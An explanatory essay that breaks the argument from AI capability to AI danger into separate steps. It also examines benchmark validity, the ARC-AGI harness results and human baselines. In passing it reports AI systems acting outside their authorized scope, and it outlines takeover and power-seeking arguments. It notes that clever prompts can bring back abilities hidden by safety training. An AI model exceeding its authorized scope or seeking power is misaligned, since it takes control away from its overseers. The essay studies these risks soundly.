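# Comparing AI and human capabilities, and what such comparisons show about danger

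## The argument from greater ability to danger, and its steps

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people mostly by giving both the same tasks and counting the successes. Companies use the results to decide which work to automate, and governments to decide what to regulate. People also use them to argue that AI is dangerous. The everyday version of this argument is roughly that AI already beats most people at examinations, programming and mathematics, that it will soon beat everyone at nearly everything, and that nobody can keep control of something cleverer than themselves.

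The conclusion may be true, but the argument moves quickly from test scores to a forecast of what will happen to people. A listener can accept or reject it without noticing which step was persuasive. Whether the argument holds has become a pressing question in late 2026. The best systems now score near the ceiling on many tests that specialists designed to be hard, and AI laboratories have reported that some of their systems acted outside their authorized scope. People readily cite high scores as proof of how a system will behave, or unauthorized actions as proof of how capable it is.

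### The chain written out

With its missing parts restored, the everyday argument has seven steps:

1. The system scores higher than people on certain tests.
2. So it has greater capability than they have at whatever the tests measure.
3. So it is more capable than people in general.
4. So it can gain power over people.
5. It has, or will have, aims that conflict with theirs.
6. It is in a position to act on those aims.
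7. So serious harm is likely.

Steps 5 and 6 are separate claims about what a system aims at and what it has access to, and someone could prove steps 1 to 4 without learning anything about either. A high score by itself establishes only step 1. It starts to count as evidence for step 2 once somebody has shown that the test measures the ability it is named after.

Most of these systems are language models. Engineers train these programs on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the trained programs can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. An agent is a language model that engineers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, and allowed to take a series of actions to complete a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

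Performance is what a system scored on particular tasks under particular conditions. Capability is, roughly, what it would reliably succeed at if someone set it to the task. Performance is evidence of capability, just as an exam mark is evidence of knowing French. A nervous pupil may know more than the mark shows, and a pupil who saw the questions beforehand may know less.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when several courses are open to it. You can't infer from a locksmith's ability to open your front door that he will do it. Further training makes him faster, but nobody thinks it makes him more likely to become a burglar. Autonomy means acting without human direction, and people use the word for the skill to finish a long job without help, for permission to work unsupervised, and for choosing one's own aims. The locksmith may have the skill to refit a whole office block alone and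 the keys to do it over a weekend, yet still open only the doors on the customer's list. A locksmith with no hostile aims may also take a job from a burglar, and in the same way the hostile aims in step 5 can belong to a person who uses the system.

### Where the argument comes from

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a warning that Alan Turing gave in 1951: a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Turing was mainly describing a loss of standing. He thought people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments.

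I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described the mechanism that later writers took up. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He held the same premise about ability as readers who are alarmed today, but he saw it as a reason to hurry, and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent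 machine."

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a definition. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, applied the word "superintelligence" to an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote it, the word covers any mind whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Either wording grants steps 2 and 3 by definition, and the inclusion of social skills gives a head start on step 4. Neither mentions aims. Bostrom's forecast is a separate claim, which *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* quotes from the same book: *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*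 (2025) has him calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. (An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.)

Writers still use the old chain of argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical study, traces the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both widely read works of 2025, back to Good and Bostrom. On El Louadi's reading, both go from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, in which a system pursues goals at odds with human ones.

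### Grace's outline of the basic case

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts sets out a more careful version of the argument so that she can look for flaws in it. She divides it into three claims about "superhuman" systems, by which she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

The first claim is that any such system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and a system with some goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. The second claim is that the outcomes these systems seek will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values or reliably instil a chosen goal, and most goals give a system a reason to want control of resources. Bad goals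 can also look good for a while. For example, a system built only to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. The third claim is that systems with bad goals could take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through an intelligence explosion or some very powerful technology, or slowly, because their greater intelligence would bring them a disproportionate share of power and resources.

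Grace takes steps 1 to 3 as given and examines the later steps, which the tests don't cover. Most often, she finds that the argument leaves out how much of something is present and how much disaster would require. For example, there may be real pressure towards goal-directed systems, but that doesn't establish that the pressure is strong enough to produce the degree of goal-directedness needed for disaster. Similarly, a system's values may differ from human ones without differing enough to be deadly.

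Grace also applies the argument to corporations. Most of the outline still makes sense with "corporation" in place of "AI system": corporations pursue goals, nobody can give them exactly human values, they can do things no individual can, and they gather power. Yet few people expect them to end humanity. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one human brain (nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). The distinction is fair, but as Grace says, a defender who relies on such a difference has to include it in the argument, where others can examine it.

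Grace came to think that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to find it overwhelmingly likely. She called this a guess made before reviewing other people's arguments. Parts of her reasoning are now dated. In one of her milder scenarios, most demand was for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which only turn an input into an output, but laboratories have since put a great deal of effort into agents.

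### The evidence that each step needs

IQ tests show how easily steps 2 and 3 can go unnoticed. Language models can score above the human average on these tests. In people, skill at such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, though critics dispute this. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that any such correlation is a finding about one species. It doesn't justify assuming that a machine with the same score has the same wider abilities.

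They also doubt that "more capable in general" has a definite meaning. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are enormously many goals and environments. Someone could list all the types of mental task, weight each one, measure a system on all of them and combine the results into a single number, but another list with other weights would be about as defensible and would give a very different number. A commentary in *Nature* nevertheless holds that language models already have general intelligence, judged by the standard that people apply to each other. Salvaggio (2026) reports and disputes this claim in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. The argument for danger may not depend on general capability, because a system that is superb at breaking into computers and hopeless at most other things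 fails step 3 but could still do damage. Someone who fears such a system would do better to leave out step 3 and name the abilities that the harm requires.

On step 4, Grace lists things besides intelligence that help anyone who wants power: money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. AI systems may or may not get them. People who take catastrophe seriously also make this distinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a chapter on why intelligence alone is not enough separates it from resources and coordination, and lists weak safeguards among the conditions for catastrophe. The word "power" is also ambiguous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that in a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking, "power" means the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent that selflessly wanted to benefit humanity would seek power in that sense.

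Defenders of the argument have their best reply to the locksmith example at step 5. They can grant that ability does not create bad aims and answer that it does not create good ones either. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states roughly as the absence of any intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals. The thesis removes a reason to expect good goals from more able systems, but it does not establish which goals a system will have, so the conflict of aims still needs separate evidence.

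Greater ability can also make a mistake more harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers systems that designers reward for outcomes rather than train to imitate people. If the designer specifies the outcome slightly wrongly, a clumsy system does little with the error, but an extraordinarily competent one finds unforeseen ways to exploit it. The danger then comes from competence, provided that the objective is wrong to begin with. The paper argues that limiting capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable results.

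The evidence for step 6 concerns access and permission, including which accounts, machines and money a system can reach and who could stop it. Step 7 needs an account of the harm and the defences against it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of the "disempowerment" of humanity and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

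The steps need separate attention because the chance that all of them hold can be much lower than the chance that any one does. Suppose a reader gives each of the six steps after the first a 90 per cent chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a chance of 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. At 70 per cent a step, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and a low result should not reassure anyone too quickly, because it covers one route to harm and does not make others, such as a plain accident, any less likely.

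People seldom state all these steps in conversation. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the reasoning behind them, from Lex Fridman podcast episodes between 2018 and early 2026. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, the argument rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The models filled in those premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, so the figure depends partly on that assumption. However, two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them.

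The study's findings on where opponents disagree matter more for the seven steps. The researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the disagreements that did not depend on any other. Claims about current facts made up 38.6 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of these root disagreements. Claims about causes made up 28.6 per cent of the premises and 40.1 per cent of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7 and 25.7 per cent. One pair was Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, who agree about the present state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure, and another benchmark result would do little to settle either question.

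### The opposite error

Some sceptics also jump from the vagueness of "intelligence" to the conclusion that there is little to fear, as an essay on superintelligence in the magazine *Persuasion* does. Kevin Kelly states the premise bluntly on his blog, The Technium: "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept."

This objection to step 3 has force, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would accept its first half, but safety does not follow from it. "Handy" is also a vague word, and nobody can rank a locksmith, a surgeon and a pilot on one scale of handiness, but the locksmith can still open the door. If no single scale exists, there is still a long list of particular abilities, some of which may be enough for a particular harm.

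Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman skill and baffling failures side by side, even within one subject. On that view, neither one odd failure nor one brilliant score shows much about a system's other abilities. When an image classifier confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do, critics conclude that nothing intelligent is going on. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

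Sceptics do better when they contest a particular step. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) contests two. Against step 5, it objects that people project human-like goals and a drive for self-preservation onto machines. Against step 4, it rejects as unrealistic the assumption that superior computation would give an artificial general intelligence (AGI) unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Both objections have the merit of being open to evidence. But step 4 requires far less than unlimited control. A machine without it could still gain enough power to do serious harm, and how much is enough depends on the harm.

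## Defining the capability to be compared

The claim that AI is better than people at programming is too vague to test. A tester has to choose the programming tasks, decide what counts as success, and set the working conditions, including the time limit, the tools and the wording of the request. Two careful testers can make different choices and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A testable claim would be narrower, such as that, given a code editor and one hour, the model repairs at least 80 of a specified set of 100 faults, and fewer than half of a specified group of programmers do as well.

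### What "can" means for a model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". They adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it whenever she chose to. Each part of the definition needs explaining before it can be applied to a language model.

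Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer proves little, because Kevin may have guessed. To show that he can do it reliably, he has to succeed across a range of vases. How often he must succeed depends on what is at stake. A bank would not accept accounts that are right only four times in five, but a tool that opens one door in five would still be useful to a burglar. Harding and Sharadin say that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

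Background conditions are the circumstances of the test. For Kevin, they include the light, the time he has with each vase and whether he may touch the glaze. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as only the mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. They count the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the company's hidden instructions and any content filters or tools as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and they think it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every test.

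On this account, a model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't assume that the model wants anything. A tester can often check whether a model is trying to do X by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt told it to answer 57 to every question, it would still answer 57 when the sum changed, which would show that it was following the instruction rather than adding.

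The definition is that a model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, its attempts at X reliably succeed across a range of questions. Failing under other conditions doesn't mean the model lacks the capability.

The definition still works well when the prompt is bad. If a tester types "23 + 34 =" beneath a list of unsolved sums, a model trained to continue text may add another unsolved sum. It has failed the question, but the best explanation is that it was extending a worksheet. The tester should set that output aside and try another prompt, perhaps one that begins with a few solved sums. If the model gets 760 of 1,000 sums right, and 200 of its 240 failures are worksheet continuations, its raw score is 76 per cent, but it succeeded in 760 of 800 attempts, or 95 per cent.

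A biased tester could make any model look capable this way, by claiming that its failures were not attempts. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to decide in advance how they will recognize an attempt, and they trust a result less the more outputs the tester has discarded.

The opposite case is a model that succeeds from memory. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found, while studying causal reasoning, that the language model GPT-4 had largely memorized one of the standard datasets of causes and effects. A model that recites a stored answer looks like one that has worked it out until someone changes the question so that the stored answer is wrong. Its score on the original questions is therefore not evidence of causal reasoning. The model may still be useful. If Kevin has memorized every vase that his auction house will ever handle, it can safely employ him, even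 though he couldn't do the job anywhere else.

The account has weaknesses, several of which Harding and Sharadin concede. For some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so the test for whether a model is trying cannot be applied. Nobody knows how much a memorized question must be reworded to count as new. Refusal is also a hard case. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it sounds wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. To handle this case, Harding and Sharadin propose requiring that some action practically open to the model would lead to success.

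No such perfect training exists. In their view, current methods make a model much less likely to attempt harmful things but leave the underlying ability mostly intact, since a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. So a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon is evidence about its propensity, but a tester who stops there hasn't found out whether it could explain.

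### Failures and successes that mislead

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. Psychologists have long had a similar difficulty in finding out what subjects can do when those subjects cannot follow instructions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, know something about gravity even though their clumsy hands drop toys. When psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if they had expected it to fall.

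A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but didn't learn its grammar.

Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Most of his cases come from image recognition. For example, some programs seemed to see nothing as people do because they confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such lists too, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. In another case, an apparently deep difference in how people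 and machines recognize objects went away when the machines chose their own fragments of pictures instead of working with fragments that suited people. But no quirk of the test seemed to explain why nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

The lesson from those older networks also applies to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a demonstration by Hu and Frank that the incidental demands of a task can hide a language model's abilities.

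Success can mislead in the same way. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues, whom Harding and Sharadin cite, traced much of that success to three crude rules, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT did much worse on questions the researchers wrote to defeat the rules.

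### Whether the test fits the ability

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If someone tests Kevin only on Yuan vases, his score supports a claim about Ming vases only so far as the two are alike. A tester can look for convergent validity, which means that different tests of one ability agree, and for discriminant validity, which means that tests of different abilities do not correlate strongly. Some AI benchmarks may lack discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a score for general capability. A high safety score may therefore partly reflect general capability.

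For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78.2 per cent) defined the ability being measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so about 59 per cent of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

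One example is AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The examiners therefore choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model can do well on the exam and still struggle with larger numbers, so its score is a poor guide to its arithmetic in general.

The counts don't show which benchmarks are valid, since an article may offer no evidence of validity for a good test, or may offer evidence and be wrong. The counts are also uncertain, because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 articles had an agreement score of about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the same review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless", which is a stronger claim than the counts can support. But in nearly half the cases the benchmark's own makers had not argued that it was valid, so the burden of proof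 is on whoever cites the score.

### Definitions of general ability

Anyone who says that AI is more capable in general needs a way to combine different abilities into one overall measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single way is right, and the three best-known proposals show why it is hard to choose one.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their "agent" is anything that acts and receives rewards, so a person counts as one. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and it keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. A more intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess. Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's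 results over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in each cannot exceed 1:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment in the set E, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

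The ranking of agents depends mostly on the weights given to environments. These can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum would have no limit. Some environments must therefore count more than others, and changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. Even giving simpler environments more weight doesn't settle the ranking, because simplicity is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language. An environment that takes twelve bits to describe in one language may take two in another, so using the second language would give it more weight and favour agents that do well in it.

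Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance across many environments but rejects this justification. The measure is also difficult to turn into a usable test. Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it is only "asymptotically computable", which means that a computer can approach the true value but never finish calculating it.

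François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can give a system skill through enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Suppose a program needs ten million games to reach a level of play that a child reaches in fifty. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the child would score far higher on a test of Chollet's kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies the idea to AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This efficiency is difficult to measure because a tester can count the moves a system makes in a new game, but can't as easily determine how much related material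 it saw in training.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their measure on tests of human ability, using ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to ten points, for a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning about new problems, but only 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

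The ten scores are weighted equally for the sake of breadth. If mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing together made up half of the total, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 68. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the plain average because a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a person badly, however good the others are. It proposes a measure that varies how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. Even at an intermediate setting, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would bring the whole score to zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't state whether success in response to a prompt is enough.

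An invented comparison shows how much can depend on the weights. The scores in this table are out of 100.

| Ability | Machine | Person | Quiz weights | Job weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 95 | 60 | 40% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 | 30% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 60 | 70 | 20% | 30% |
| Learning from experience | 15 | 90 | 10% | 40% |

With the quiz weights the machine wins by 78.5 to 62, and with the job weights the person wins by 73 to 51.5. Both results are correct and are calculated from the same scores. The choice of weights could not change the winner if one side were at least as good at everything on the list, which is roughly how Bostrom defines superintelligence. Otherwise, "more capable in general" means more capable under a particular weighting, and anyone who makes the claim should say which one.

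### One model with two scores

Tests of the same ability on the same benchmark can still produce very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. Each result used a different harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in the other.

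In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long conversation instead of losing the early part. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings, but that accounts for very little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

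OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

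On Harding and Sharadin's account, the 99.9 per cent is the better evidence of what Astra can do. Their definition requires success under some set of conditions, and they recommend comparing models with each one at its best. They would rule out a harness that gave the model the answers, but this one returns the model's own earlier thinking. There is also a case for the lower figure. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, and deciding what to remember is arguably part of learning. Whether the loss of memory is an unfair demand, like asking a baby to use its hands, or a fair part of the test depends on what ability the test is meant to measure.

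The choice also depends on what the figure is for. Someone ranking models from different companies needs scores from the common harness, and someone buying Astra as a product needs a score measured under the conditions in which they will use it. Anyone worried about misuse should look at the higher score, since a criminal will use the best harness available, and should treat that score as a minimum, because a better harness may appear later.

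Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but the change of harness accounted for about 40 per cent of the apparent gain.

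Readers often can't make this correction themselves. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When more than one organization had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

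A person has no exact counterpart of a harness, though a mixture of memory, notebook and tools comes nearest. The roughly 500 members of the public who set ARC Prize's baseline had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they did remember what they had been thinking a moment before. A person playing under the Standard harness's conditions would forget their reasoning after each move and start again from a few notes. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning, so in that respect it is closer to how the human testers played. But the preserved record may also be more exact than human memory, which makes it a little like the scratch pad the testers didn't have.

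Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels when run in the adapter at the maximum setting. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Human programmers also rely on editors, search engines and colleagues, and few employers would test a programmer without them.

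## Choosing the humans and matching the conditions

ARC-AGI-3's scoring compares models with people, but most benchmarks only give the share of questions a model got right. To compare that share with human performance, researchers have to give the same questions to a stated group of people, whose measured performance is called the human baseline. Whether the model scores above the baseline can depend on which group they choose.

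### How to run a fair comparison

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a model is better than lawyers at finding errors in contracts. It first has to decide which lawyers to compare the model with, because trainees and specialists in shipping contracts would produce very different baselines. If it chooses lawyers who have reviewed commercial contracts for at least five years, it should then draw a sample from that whole population. If it tests only whoever is free in its own office, nobody can tell whether lawyers elsewhere would do better or worse.

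The lawyers need some practice with the testing software, or their scores will partly measure how quickly they learn to use it. They also need a reason to try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study that paid 458 members of the public about $130 each for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Even a sensible payment scheme like this can distort the scores a little, because players with limited time earn the most by giving up early on hard games. The study may therefore understate what patient players could do.

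The firm should give the lawyers and the model the same contracts, instructions and reference material. ARC Prize told both people and models which actions were available in its games, and didn't tell either group that this was an ARC test.

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. When OpenAI tested its model o1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics exams, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one answer per problem. The score rose to 83 per cent when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 answers, and to 93 per cent when it ranked 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. A pupil submits one answer per problem, so 74 per cent is the fairest figure to compare with a pupil's score, although a pupil who finishes early can also work a problem twice.

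Time is harder to match because a model can follow many lines of reasoning at once, so an hour of its time is not equivalent to an hour of a lawyer's. Matching cost is a rough substitute. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at an estimated $200 a task, and 88 per cent at an estimated $20,000 a task. Both scores show what the model could do, but an employer would also want to know the price of each.

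Both sides' scores also need a margin of error. Suppose a firm has 20 lawyers each review 100 contracts, and they find the error in 78 per cent of them on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between lawyers. The model finds 84 per cent. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the lawyers' average is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The model's score is uncertain by about 7, because it might have done better or worse on another 100 contracts. If these errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 8 points, which is more than the model's lead of 6. The firm can't yet say that the model is better, and testing more contracts would narrow the margin more than testing more lawyers.

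Readers can judge a comparison only if the testers publish details of the participants and the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks AI developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how testers recruited them. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

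Published baselines often fall short of this. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They turned their recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines from tests of general-purpose models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between people and models, even though developers often use them to claim "super-human" performance.

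Wei also co-wrote a later paper, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which lists the main faults that reviews have found in human baselines: small samples, samples of whoever was easy to reach, different test items for people and models, and no report of uncertainty. A small sample makes the baseline unreliable but doesn't bias it in either direction. A sample of graduate students or colleagues probably sets the bar too high for a claim about people in general and too low for a claim about specialists. Different items can favour either side. For example, if people answer easier questions than the model does, the model will look worse than it is.

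### An average person or a panel

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. A player sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The *ARC-AGI-2* page from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives the average human score as 60 per cent. It also reports that each evaluation task was solved by at least two people, which is why ARC Prize can say that humans solve 100 per cent of the benchmark. A model that scored 95 per cent would be far above human level if the baseline were the average score, but below it if the baseline were 100 per cent.

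Both figures come from research by Chollet and colleagues, who tested 407 people in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and were paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Looking at a grid for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so the failures include some grids that people looked at briefly and skipped.

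ARC Prize then kept only the tasks that at least two people had solved, at least in part, within their first two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that about nine or ten people tried each task on average. The 100 per cent therefore follows from the selection rule, and ARC Prize could report it without anyone scoring 100 per cent. The average participant attempted about 33 grids, so the study can't show how one able person would do on a full evaluation set of 120 tasks.

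| What "human" refers to | Human figure | A model at 95% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average score reported by Epoch AI | 60% | above |
| Attempts at all candidate grids | 62% | above |
| Attempts at grids, after selection | 66% | above |
| Attempts grouped by task, after selection | 75% | above |
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% | below |

A panel's score depends heavily on its size. If only one person in ten can solve a task, a panel of ten has about a 65 per cent chance of including somebody who can, and a panel of fifty has a chance of more than 99 per cent. *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study of the original ARC puzzles, found that for 98.8 per cent of the tasks, at least one of about ten online participants succeeded, and predicted that the figure would rise if 1,000 people tried each task. Some very hard tasks can also pass ARC Prize's two-solver rule by luck. With ten testers,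 a task that only one person in ten can solve has about a 26 per cent chance of passing.

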